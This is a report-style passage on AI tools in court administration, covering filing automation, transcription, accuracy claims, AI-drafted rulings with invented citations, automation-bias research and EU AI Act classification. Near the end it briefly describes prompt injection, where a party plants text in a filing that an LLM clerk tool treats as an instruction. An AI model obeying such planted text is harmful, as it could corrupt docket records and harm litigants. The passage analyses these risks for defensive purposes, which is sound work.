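When someone files a document electronically, a clerk checks that it meets the court's minimum standards and accepts or rejects it. Some Texas courts now use software from CSI and Tyler Technologies for this check. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*, the software combines AI with robotic process automation, which imitates a clerk's clicks and typing. One court started with a single type of case and added others as staff came to trust the results.

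The software could run day and night, but the court switched it off outside business hours. It had replaced one queue with another, because staff still had to review the filings it approved. They had been arriving on Monday mornings to find two and a half days' worth waiting, and they felt permanently behind.

Dallas County, where late releases from jail followed the switch to Odyssey in 2023, has also added AI to its filing process. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* describes a gradual introduction with people overseeing the software. Tyler gave the county one of its own awards for this in 2026. John Warren, the county clerk, told the company that "if you push for quantity, you may have to sacrifice quality". According to Tyler's *Vision and Control*, Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, was the first in Georgia to automate the acceptance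 of filings in two courts with different legal requirements. These accounts are good evidence that the counties use the software, but because they are advertising, they are weak evidence that it works well.

Other tools answer questions without changing the case file. *AI Initiative*, from the Clerk of the Superior Court in Maricopa County, describes Cleo, a chatbot for the public, and YODA, which helps staff find policies and procedures. Cleo uses machine translation only on the questions it receives, and native speakers write its Spanish answers. A translation error can therefore make Cleo misinterpret a question, but it cannot introduce a wrong deadline into an answer already written in Spanish.

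German courts have used software for tasks closer to a judge's own work. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart has used a program called OLGA to pick out the facts in thousands of diesel emissions appeals and group similar cases so that judges can handle them together.

### England and Wales: from trials to daily use

In February 2025 Sackman told Parliament that HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) had no live AI systems, only early tests. HMCTS issued an AI Adoption Plan in April 2026, and at the end of that month it introduced automated transcription in the tribunal that hears immigration and asylum appeals. The software produces a written record of a hearing almost at once, and HMCTS says judges must check that the record is accurate. HMCTS has also tested AI summaries in the same tribunal.

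Asylum appeals often depend on whether someone has told a consistent story, so a transcript that drops the word "not" could make an honest witness look unreliable. Checking a whole transcript against the recording takes at least as long as the hearing and would use up much of the time the software saves, so judges will more likely check only the passages that seem important or odd. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and a transcript that reads smoothly gives them little reason to doubt it. Even an attentive reader may not notice that the software left out a sentence.

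The Crown Court at Preston and Isleworth is testing a tool for listing, which means deciding which cases go into which courtroom on which day. The tool predicts how long a trial will take and how likely it is to be "cracked" (ended without a trial, for example by a late guilty plea) or "ineffective" (postponed). Listing officers and judges use the predictions to plan. Wrong predictions leave courtrooms empty or make trials wait longer, which is serious for a defendant in custody. The errors are easy to see because everyone learns how long the trial actually took.

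HMCTS is also testing an AI search tool and assistant on Common Platform to help judges and legal advisers in the magistrates' courts find information. In the Family Court, it is exploring whether AI can remove names from judgments before publication. It plans to use automated document processing for divorce and probate, according to HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026), which records a March meeting with lawyers' organisations. At the time, AI agents that carry out tasks themselves were only a longer-term possibility. HMCTS has not described any tool that enters a sentence, warrant or release order into Common Platform without a clerk.

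One of HMCTS's busiest tools may not use AI. Since June 2025, staff at the Civil National Business Centre have used a correspondence tool built with Microsoft's PowerApps. It has processed more than 1.4 million tasks and automatically sorts at least 70% of emails. HMCTS does not say in its annual report whether the tool uses AI. Either fixed rules that look for certain words or machine learning could do this kind of sorting. Britain's foreign ministry uses machine learning to sort its own mail, according to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*. At the March meeting, HMCTS described email triage on Microsoft's Power Platform, the family of products that includes PowerApps, as still under development. It expected to save 7% of the staff time spent on routing emails. This may be a second tool or an extension of the first.

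The 70% figure is the share of emails the tool sorts, not the share it sorts correctly. An email routed to the wrong team might sit unread, as misdirected warrants have in prison inboxes.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The best available accuracy figure from a court body comes from Texas. The National Center for State Courts reports that the filing software was about 60% accurate when the court first switched it on. Staff reviewed its decisions and fed back corrections, and accuracy rose to "almost 95%", which the Center calls better than human performance. The Center does not give the number of filings tested, the definition of an error or the clerks' own accuracy, so readers cannot check the comparison. HMCTS calls its pilot results promising but gives no error rates for transcription or summaries.

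*On the Docket*, by the vendor Tyler Technologies, reports a lower figure. A county automated simple, low-volume filings with 85% accuracy, which Tyler presents as an early success. Such filings include changes of address and notices that a lawyer is joining or leaving a case. If the tool got 15% of them wrong and nobody corrected the errors, some defendants would never receive their hearing notices.

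At Dallas County's volume, 95% accuracy would mean about 10,000 wrong decisions a month if every envelope went through the software. Many would be harmless, and staff would catch others. The percentage also combines two kinds of error. If the software wrongly rejects a filing, the lawyer hears about it and can file again, though perhaps after a deadline has passed. Nobody gets a message when the software wrongly accepts a filing or attaches it to the wrong case.

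The number of filings tested also affects how precisely staff can estimate accuracy. If they checked 200 filings and found 190 correct, the 95% interval for the true accuracy, calculated as in the previous section, would be about 91% to 98%. To estimate an accuracy of around 95% to within one percentage point, they would need to check about 1,800 filings.

Average accuracy can also hide a dangerous failure on a rare type of document. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings in a month, of which 50 ask a judge to recall a warrant. If the software misfiled all 50 and handled everything else perfectly, its accuracy would be 99.5%. To find out whether the tool was safe, the court would have to test warrant requests separately, and collect several months of them to have a large enough sample.

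In Texas the accuracy figure depended on staff reviewing the software's decisions, and they spent "less and less time" on this as the software improved. That was a sensible use of their time, but it made it harder for the court to notice if the software got worse, for instance after a change in the law or in a form. Reviewing a random sample every month would take little time and keep the measurement going.

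In a fairer comparison, the software and two clerks would handle the same filings without seeing each other's answers, and a supervisor would settle every disagreement. This would show how often clerks make mistakes and whether they and the software make them on the same documents. If they do, having a clerk review the software's work adds less protection than it seems to.

### Drafts that reached the docket

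The best-documented AI errors in courts so far come from judges' offices. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes in them. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain.

In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. The draft opinion went onto the docket on 30 June. On 22 July, defence lawyers wrote to the judge about errors in it. Neals (2025) explained that the intern had broken the law school's policy and the office's ban on such tools, which had only been given verbally. Neals has since put the ban in writing.

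In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to compile docket information for a temporary restraining order. The order, issued on 20 July, paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The court replaced it three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for corrections. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and now has a second law clerk review every draft. Wingate's letter also gives the wrong year in the case number twice.

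Both judges said that their offices normally review each draft at several levels, and that these drafts had skipped that review. Neither explained who had put the unreviewed draft on the docket or why nothing had prevented it. A draft written without AI could have reached the docket in the same way, though it would probably have contained fewer invented or mistaken details.

The judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley had asked them to put the originals back on the docket to preserve the history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Neither judge did, but both noted the removal on the docket, and the clerks' offices keep copies. Wingate's original is also attached to a motion in the case.

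In Georgia, a trial judge refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce in an order that relied on cases that do not exist. When she appealed, her former husband's lawyer defended the order in a brief that cited more invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided on the same day that Neals's draft went onto the docket, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice, and had used AI.

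Rules on court staff's use of AI would not have prevented that error, because it could have happened without anyone at the court using AI. A clerk would have entered the signed order on the docket like any other.

In all three cases, an opposing party found the errors because it had a reason to read the ruling closely. Docket entries are rarely read that closely, so one can't infer much from the small number of AI incidents reported in clerks' offices. No national count exists even for lawyers' AI errors. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, told Grassley that it knew of such cases only anecdotally and did not systematically track judges' responses to them.

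AI use is already common in judges' offices. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. A majority of the 112 who answered used AI at least occasionally. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

### Who has to check the output

The federal judiciary's interim guidance, sent to all its courts on 31 July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with AI. It also encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. These are recommendations, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The National Center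 for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state that required AI training for judges.

Some state courts have gone further. New York's first AI policy, issued in October 2025, covers clerks and other non-judicial staff as well as judges, according to Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. California's rule 10.430, adopted the same year, requires any court that does not ban generative AI (AI that produces text, images or similar material) to have a policy on how its staff may use it. A separate advisory standard covers judges' use of it in deciding cases.

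The earlier model policy from California Courts (2025) requires users to correct errors and invented content ("hallucinations") and makes them responsible for the result. It also requires a label on work for the public if AI produced a substantial portion of it, whereas the final rule requires disclosure only if AI produced all of it. A clerk who changed one word of an AI-drafted notice would therefore not have to label it under the final rule.

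In England and Wales, guidance for judges makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets out HMCTS's own nine principles for AI, which include reliability, clear accountability and a right for people to contest what an AI system produces. HMCTS says it tests, reviews and monitors every tool before and after introducing it. People can use the right to contest only if they know that AI was involved. Someone arrested because of a wrong court entry has no way to tell whether it came from a clerk, a database or a language model.

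All these rules depend heavily on a person checking the output. A judge can realistically check one draft opinion, although such checks failed in New Jersey and Mississippi. Checking is much harder in a filing office. If Dallas County's clerks spent just one minute on each of 200,000 envelopes a month, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or more than 20 full-time staff. A court that buys the software to save that time will be tempted to check less, and the rules described here set no maximum error rate or minimum amount of checking.

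### The EU's exemption for administrative tasks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. High-risk systems must meet requirements including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.

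Recital 61, part of the EU AI Act's introductory text, says that the high-risk classification should not extend to "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples, and the table lists some of them with the harm that an error could cause.

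| Task given to an AI system | Status under the draft guidelines | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment | High-risk | Decide a case wrongly |
| Selecting key arguments from a transcript for a judge | May be high-risk | Leave out a decisive point |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk | Make a witness seem inconsistent |
| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task | Delay a case |
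| Picking out the parties' names for a summons | Not normally high-risk | Summon the wrong person |
| Finding addresses and sending documents | Not high-risk | Cause a missed hearing |
| Verifying the payment of court fees | Not high-risk | End an appeal |
| Recording a recalled warrant or a release order | Not among the examples | Put or keep someone in jail |

A fault in verifying fees at HMCTS's immigration tribunal may have wrongly ended as many as 95 appeals. HMCTS did not attribute the fault to AI, and Britain is outside the EU. But if an AI system made the same mistake in an EU country, it would be verifying fees, a task the Commission lists as purely administrative. The mistake would still considerably affect the administration of justice for the people whose appeals ended.

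In American courts, a notice sent to the wrong address could lead to a bench warrant and an arrest. In its draft, the Commission accepts that transcription mistakes may also affect fundamental rights, but says this does not in itself make a transcription system high-risk, because its purpose is only to record what people said.

The weakness is clearer with an imagined tool that listens to hearings and drafts docket entries. The judge recalls a warrant, the tool drafts an entry for a rescheduled hearing, the clerk approves it, and the warrant stays active. On its face, recital 61 should not protect this as an administrative tool, because recording a warrant plainly affects an individual case. Even without that protection, the tool would be high-risk only if it fit one of the uses in Annex III, and it neither interprets the law nor applies it to facts. The draft's term "judicial authority"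 also excludes bodies that run the courts rather than decide cases.

The law enforcement section of Annex III would probably not cover it either. That section lists polygraphs, evaluation of evidence, profiling of suspects and predictions about victims or offenders, but not the records police use to decide whom to arrest. The gap exists because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, whereas the harm in Alameda, Shelby County and North Carolina came from how police and jails used routine entries.

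There are good arguments for keeping the exemption. Most court administration is harmless, and a small court should not need a full compliance process for a tool that books interpreters. The Act's high-risk category for courts was meant to protect judges' decisions from bias and error. Odyssey's failures in Alameda did not involve AI, so no AI law would have prevented those arrests. A general duty to keep accurate warrant and custody records, whatever software a court uses, would cover more of the cases in the earlier sections than a wider definition of high-risk AI.

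These arguments do not justify treating a tool that enters warrants the same way as one that books interpreters. The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they pose risks comparable to those already listed. It could add AI systems that create or change records that officials rely on to arrest, detain or release people. This would cover the docketing tool but not most office software.

The draft is stricter about combinations of tools. If a transcription system feeds another that summarises the main arguments for a judge, the Commission would assess them as one system, which could be high-risk. If EU rules applied to the transcription that HMCTS introduced in April 2026, it would fall outside the high-risk rules, but adding the summaries HMCTS has been testing might bring it within them. A supplier also cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to approve the output.

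None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the Commission opened its consultation on the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). They will not be legally binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act will use them as a starting point. If the final version keeps the present examples, courts in the EU will be able to use AI for warrant entries after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

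## Which of these failures language-model tools would repeat

An LLM clerk tool usually works alongside a court's case management system. It reads an order or a filing and proposes an entry, which the existing system stores and passes to the police or the jail. The tool can therefore do more to prevent data-entry errors than failures that happen after someone saves the entry.

### Typing and coding

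Slow data entry put people in jail in Alameda and Sonoma counties, and it is the failure these tools are most likely to ease. Tyler Technologies says filings in Dallas County that used to wait 48 hours now reach judges within a day. According to CSI's slides for the Texas Judicial Council (2024), its software there classifies each new filing, compares it with the details the lawyer typed, accepts or returns it, and then updates the clerk's case management system. In Palm Beach County, Florida, over 40% of filings went through without anyone handling them.

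Both companies sell the software, but the claim about speed is easy to believe. Alameda's clerks would have had far less to type if a tool had drafted each entry from the judge's order. Some of the gain needs no language model, though. An LLM tool could have filled in the second tab that Alameda's clerks forgot, but a few lines of ordinary code would have done it every time.

Language-model tools would probably enter wrong codes too. A hurried clerk picks the wrong line from a list, but a language model picks a wrong code that is close in meaning to the right one, which is harder to spot. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a similar choice by asking people to name the law that applied to illegal online content while an AI tool gave them wrong advice. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the advice was plainly out of scope than when it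 was a near miss. Many docket codes are close enough to be confused in this way, such as those for a recalled warrant and a rescheduled hearing.

Accuracy also varies a lot between fields. *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (2024) tested LLMs on extracting facts from eviction files. The models identified the outcome of the case correctly 94.9% of the time, but they were right only 68.8% of the time about whether the court had issued an execution, the order that allows an eviction to go ahead, partly because of poor scans. Today's models would do better, but a court should still separately test the fields where an error could lead to someone losing their home or liberty.

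Data conversion is a better use of a model. It could draft the table that maps old codes to new ones, and a clerk who knew the law could check each line once. Someone reading Alameda's table would have had a good chance of noticing that drug registrations were being converted to sex offender registrations. Having the model convert each record separately would be worse, because its mistakes could be scattered among thousands of correct records.

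### Links between systems

A broken interface would still fail if a language model wrote the entries. If Odyssey never passed on the dismissal of Timia Chaplin's warrant, as the lawyers say, a language model that wrote the same correct entry would not have prevented the second arrest.

An LLM tool also adds links of its own, such as one to the company that runs the model. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in one LLM-based personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. Its 4,286 automatic tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. One system is weak evidence, but court errors came to light in much the same way.

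Language models can make a failed search harder to notice. If a search for active warrants fails and returns nothing, ordinary software may show a blank screen, while a model asked to summarise the result may write that the defendant has no active warrants.

The AI pilot at Wandsworth prison finds warrants sent to the wrong inbox, but it could not have found the notifications that HMCTS's email system never delivered. Ordinary delivery receipts would have shown that those were missing.

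Courts can avoid a launch like Shelby County's, where several systems changed in one week, by trying an LLM tool on one kind of document and switching it off if it fails. The danger returns if a vendor supplies the tool as part of a new case management system, because staff would have one more product to check when an order went missing.

### Hidden documents and wrong rules

LLM tools would repeat the British tribunals' problem of hidden documents and could make it worse. A tool can summarise only the documents it retrieves, so if Core Case Data had hidden a doctor's letter, the summary would have left it out and still seemed complete. A judge reading the papers might notice a reference to the missing letter, but a judge reading only the summary would not have that chance.

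A tool could help if staff had it list every document the papers mention and then look for each one. Asking it whether anything is missing works less well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten research papers, and all the AI reviewers struggled with errors of omission.

Washington's release dates were wrong because the request to the programmers covered only half of a court ruling. A language model given the same request would most likely have written the same wrong formula. If it had also been given the ruling, it might have caught the missing half. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in which LLMs turned American benefits policy into code. The LLMs did better when the instructions were detailed and the logic was simple, but Washington's sentencing rules are complex. The project concluded that people must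 review the results.

Faster programming could still have helped Arizona's prisons apply the new drug law sooner. It would have helped less in Washington, where the repair spent most of its time waiting in a queue. Managers do approve cheap repairs more readily, however.

A prison should not use a language model to calculate each release date from scratch, because one careful check can reveal a mistake in a formula applied to every date but can't be relied on to catch a model's occasional errors.

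### Comparing the judge's order with the warrant

The strongest argument for these tools is that they could check records that nobody has time to check now. If a clerk never enters a warrant recall, it appears only in the judge's order or the hearing recording, and few courts could pay someone to review them all.

A language model could read each order and pick out the case number and the decision. An ordinary program would then look up the warrant and alert a clerk if it was still active, since that step needs no language model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a legal text is still in force and compares them with a plain lookup in the status record, which flags exactly the clauses that the record marks as replaced.

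A trial by Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court suggests that courts could benefit from this kind of checking. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these cases a year, with about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4%, awarded less in 10%, and had the creditor correct its papers first in 32%.

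They then built an LLM tool that checks each requirement and quotes the passages behind its answer. In a test with 66 law students, those using the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, against 88% for those without it, and were 26% faster. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, while the unaided students caught 11. The difference was smaller for defects that should have blocked the judgment altogether: students with the tool caught nine of 11, and those without it caught eight.

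The people who built the tool also ran the trial, and the students had ten minutes a case and a checklist, which court staff lack. But the task is similar to the one proposed here, since both involve comparing a document with a requirement. An alert about a warrant is also fairly safe, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of a clerk's time and a missed mismatch leaves the record as wrong as it already was.

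### Failures that are new

Odyssey lost orders and kept invalid ones active, but it did not make up new ones. Language models can produce plausible statements with no basis in the source. The closest large-scale evidence comes from medicine, where "AI scribes" write notes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 565 notes by three commercial scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A docket entry is much shorter than a clinical note and leaves less room for invention, but one invented condition of release could lead to an arrest.

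Omissions may be the bigger problem. Developers often use a second model to check the first one's work. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. Guessing would identify the flawed note 50% of the time. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

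They did better when they listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The two methods that worked this way still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and raised false alarms on 3% and 6% of sound notes. On real notes from the commercial products, they caught more but raised many more false alarms. The better detector flagged 85% of the notes with omissions and 44% of those in which the audit had found nothing wrong. For a court, the equivalent check would be to list each order in the hearing transcript and look for it on the docket.

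People leave things out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in 50 AI drafts. When doctors wrote the notes by hand, 21 of 36 left out the same items. Five of the six doctors who used the drafts deleted the fabrication, but the least experienced did not.

The risk grows when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 fields of work. By the end, the best models available in April 2026 had corrupted 25% of the content on average, though stronger models have come out since. A tool that rewrites a running summary after every hearing runs this risk, unlike one that adds a single entry to a docket.

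Language models can also make different decisions about the same content when only the file format changes, as *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) reports. Running the task three times and taking the majority answer did not solve this, because the model repeated the error each time. Converting files to a format that had proved stable cut inconsistent decisions by 44%. In a court, identically worded release orders might arrive as a clean PDF from one judge and a scanned fax from another. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of LLMs on judicial tasks, treats inconsistency as a separate risk category, alongside inaccuracy, bias and overreach into the judge's role.

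A tool can also change without the court doing anything, because commercial models may behave differently after their providers update them. For this reason, *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on US regulations, recorded the version and date of every model call. A court that tested its tool in March cannot assume that the results still hold after an update in April. Conventional software also changes with updates, but a programmer can compare the old and new code line by line, which is not possible with a model's behaviour.

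Many courts may also come to rely on one model. Clerks in 50 counties make different mistakes, so a county with an unusual number of active warrants stands out. If one model misreads a new state form, all 50 counties get the same error and none stands out. The error is easier to correct everywhere once someone finds it, but finding it may take years, as it did in Washington. Checking with a different company's model only partly solves this, because Fox and colleagues found the same weakness with omissions in a second family of models.

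The last new danger is prompt injection, in which someone with an interest in the case plants text in a filing that a language model may treat as an instruction. Older court software stores a filing's text without acting on it. The harm depends on what the tool can do without approval, so it would be greatest in a system that accepts filings and updates the docket by itself.

### How well people check AI output

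Most courts plan to manage these risks by having a person approve the output. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to clerks' work. The researchers gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The others saw suggestions presented as coming from a chatbot, and the researchers set the accuracy of those suggestions between 53% and 100%.

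Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised caseworkers' average score by 27 points, to 76%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds compared with no suggestion, so many gave up an answer they would have got right alone. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. A clerk reviewing a tool's entries may therefore also change some correct ones into wrong ones.

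Doctors have done no better at catching planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a 2025 study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Ninety percent said they trusted the AI.

Training did not remove automation bias in one randomised trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half saw ChatGPT suggestions with errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than the other half's. The doctors could ignore the suggestions, but about 70% of all participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When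 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions from an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

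Clerks may do better than these results suggest, because they can compare a proposed entry with the signed order, whereas a diagnosis takes judgement. A 2025 review of the research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when professionals did tasks from their own jobs. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

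In another respect, the experiments may understate how many errors a court reviewer would miss. The researchers planted errors in 20% to 50% of the doctors' cases, and in 30% of the mammograms that followed a warm-up. If a clerk tool is wrong once in 200 entries, its reviewer will approve long runs of correct ones. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of those images.

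Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote made this worse, because most people missed the same rare cells. A court with two reviewers should therefore recheck an entry if either objects. If each independently caught half the errors, together they would catch three-quarters. In practice they would catch fewer, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

Screen design also matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which used items where the model was unsure, showing people the model's evidence without its verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong. On a similar set of 122 difficult items in *Toward Human-AI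 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. A clerk tool could highlight the line of the order that mentions the warrant and let the clerk choose the code, though this would save less time.

### An illustrative estimate

To illustrate with assumed figures, suppose a court's tool drafts 2,000 entries a day. That volume is realistic, since Palm Beach County automates more than 50,000 documents a month, according to Tyler Technologies. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong, the tool makes ten errors a day. If reviewers catch 70% of them, three a day remain, or 750 in a year of 250 working days. If 5% of entries concern custody or warrants, and the tool gets these wrong as often as the rest, about 38 of the 750 errors are in those entries.

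The result depends heavily on the catch rate. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields, so a 70% catch rate is the bottom of the implied range. The table also uses rates from the experiments above.

| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Errors left per day | Errors left per year | Of which custody or warrants |
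|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Best inspection figure in Garza and colleagues | 1.6 | 400 | 20 |
| 70% | Worst inspection figure in Garza and colleagues | 3 | 750 | 38 |
| 49% | Students looking for rare cells | 5.1 | 1,275 | 64 |
| 35% | Most that doctors caught of any planted error in AI drafts | 6.5 | 1,625 | 81 |
| 0% | No review | 10 | 2,500 | 125 |

These are wrong entries, not arrests. Some would be harmless, such as a misspelt street, and someone might correct others in time.

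The assumed error rate is lower than the rates reported for court software in Texas and Florida. The National Center for State Courts gives an accuracy of nearly 95% for the Texas filing software, which would make every figure in the table about ten times as large. Thomson Reuters' *Humanizing Justice* gives 98% to 99% for a 2018 pilot in Palm Beach County, where staff audited every document the software had processed. That would make the figures two to four times as large. Neither accuracy figure covers warrant entries specifically.

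Clerks make errors too. Garza and colleagues pooled 84 papers on medical research data, published between 1978 and 2008. One person typing data made errors in 0.29% of fields, and the rate fell to 0.14% when two people typed the same data and reconciled the differences. At 0.29%, clerks typing 2,000 entries a day with no review would leave 1,450 errors a year, almost twice as many as the tool would leave if reviewers caught 70% of its errors. If reviewers caught less than 42%, the tool would leave more errors than a single typist.

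The comparison treats each docket entry as one field, although an entry may have several. It also assumes that clerks only copy. When people had to read medical records and pick out the relevant facts, 6.57% of fields were wrong. A clerk who works out what to enter from a judge's remarks is doing something between copying and picking out facts. The error rate also depends on whether researchers count fields or records. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a large tobacco survey in India in which typists got 0.7% of fields wrong in the files on individuals. But each record had about 160 fields, and 24% of records contained at least one error.

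A court can depend less on the share of errors a tool catches by also checking entries that nobody has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, reviewing the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases brought the total to 25.

### Tasks ranked by the harm of a silent error

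A court that can check only some of a tool's work should start with the tasks near the top of this table. The order is a judgement based first on loss of liberty, then on how many people one error can affect and how long it can go unnoticed.

| Rank | Task for the tool | What a silent error can do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing the program that calculates release dates | Free or hold hundreds of people at the wrong time | Someone repeating the sum from the law itself |
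| 2 | Recording warrants and recalls | Lead to an arrest months later | Often nothing until police run the name |
| 3 | Recording release orders, bail and sentences | Keep someone in jail or free someone too soon | A complaint from a person held, but rarely from one freed |
| 4 | Summarising evidence or transcribing hearings for a judge | Decide an appeal without a key fact | A party who reads the decision closely |
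| 5 | Entering addresses and hearing dates | Cause a missed hearing, then a bench warrant | The missed hearing, by which time a warrant may follow |
| 6 | Accepting and sorting filings | Delay a case or lose a request | The person who filed it |
| 7 | Finding office policies for staff | Send a clerk to the wrong procedure | A colleague who knows the rule |
| 8 | Alerting clerks when an order and a warrant disagree | Leave an existing error in place | Whatever would have revealed it before |

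A task can rank higher depending on the document involved. Sorting a change of address belongs in sixth place, but misfiling a motion to recall a warrant can do as much harm as failing to record the recall. The alerts rank last only while the tool cannot change the warrant itself and clerks keep up their other checks. If staff came to treat a day without alerts as proof that every recall had gone through, a mismatch the tool missed would be as dangerous as an unrecorded recall.

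## Audit trails, correction and rollback

A software fix at the end of October 2016 stopped Odyssey from labelling Alameda County's drug offenders as sex offenders. Such a fix does not help people whom police have already arrested because of the wrong label. Someone still has to find and correct the records that carry it, and tell the police and the people concerned about the error.

A court needs three separate things when its software goes wrong. Rollback returns the software to an earlier version that worked. Data restoration puts the correct records back. Corrective action repairs the effects of errors that have already reached other people, for example by telling police that a warrant is void.

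Courts can repair faulty software long before they put right the cases it affected. In January 2025, HMCTS finished repairing software that had hidden tribunal documents, but the first claimant known to have been offered a new hearing because of the fault had to wait until that autumn. Washington's prisons protected people sooner by checking release dates by hand for more than three weeks before the corrected program was ready.

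### What pauses and phases achieved

The best evidence for pausing a rollout comes from North Carolina, where staff found 179 deleted release orders while Mecklenburg County was still waiting to join. The evidence from England and Wales is weaker. Antonia Romeo, the top official at the Ministry of Justice, told the Public Accounts Committee that the original pause in the Common Platform rollout was the right decision and left HMCTS in a good position to resume, but she gave no figures for errors before and after the pause. HMCTS fixed the undelivered notifications by adding email capacity, which it could have done without pausing.

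Pausing a rollout protects only the courts that have not yet switched, so it works best before anyone depends on the system. In March 2026 HMCTS had still not decided whether to roll out its digital service for private family law cases because of unresolved technical problems, according to its *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026). A service that has not launched creates no wrong records to correct, though it is not yet known what errors this delay prevented.

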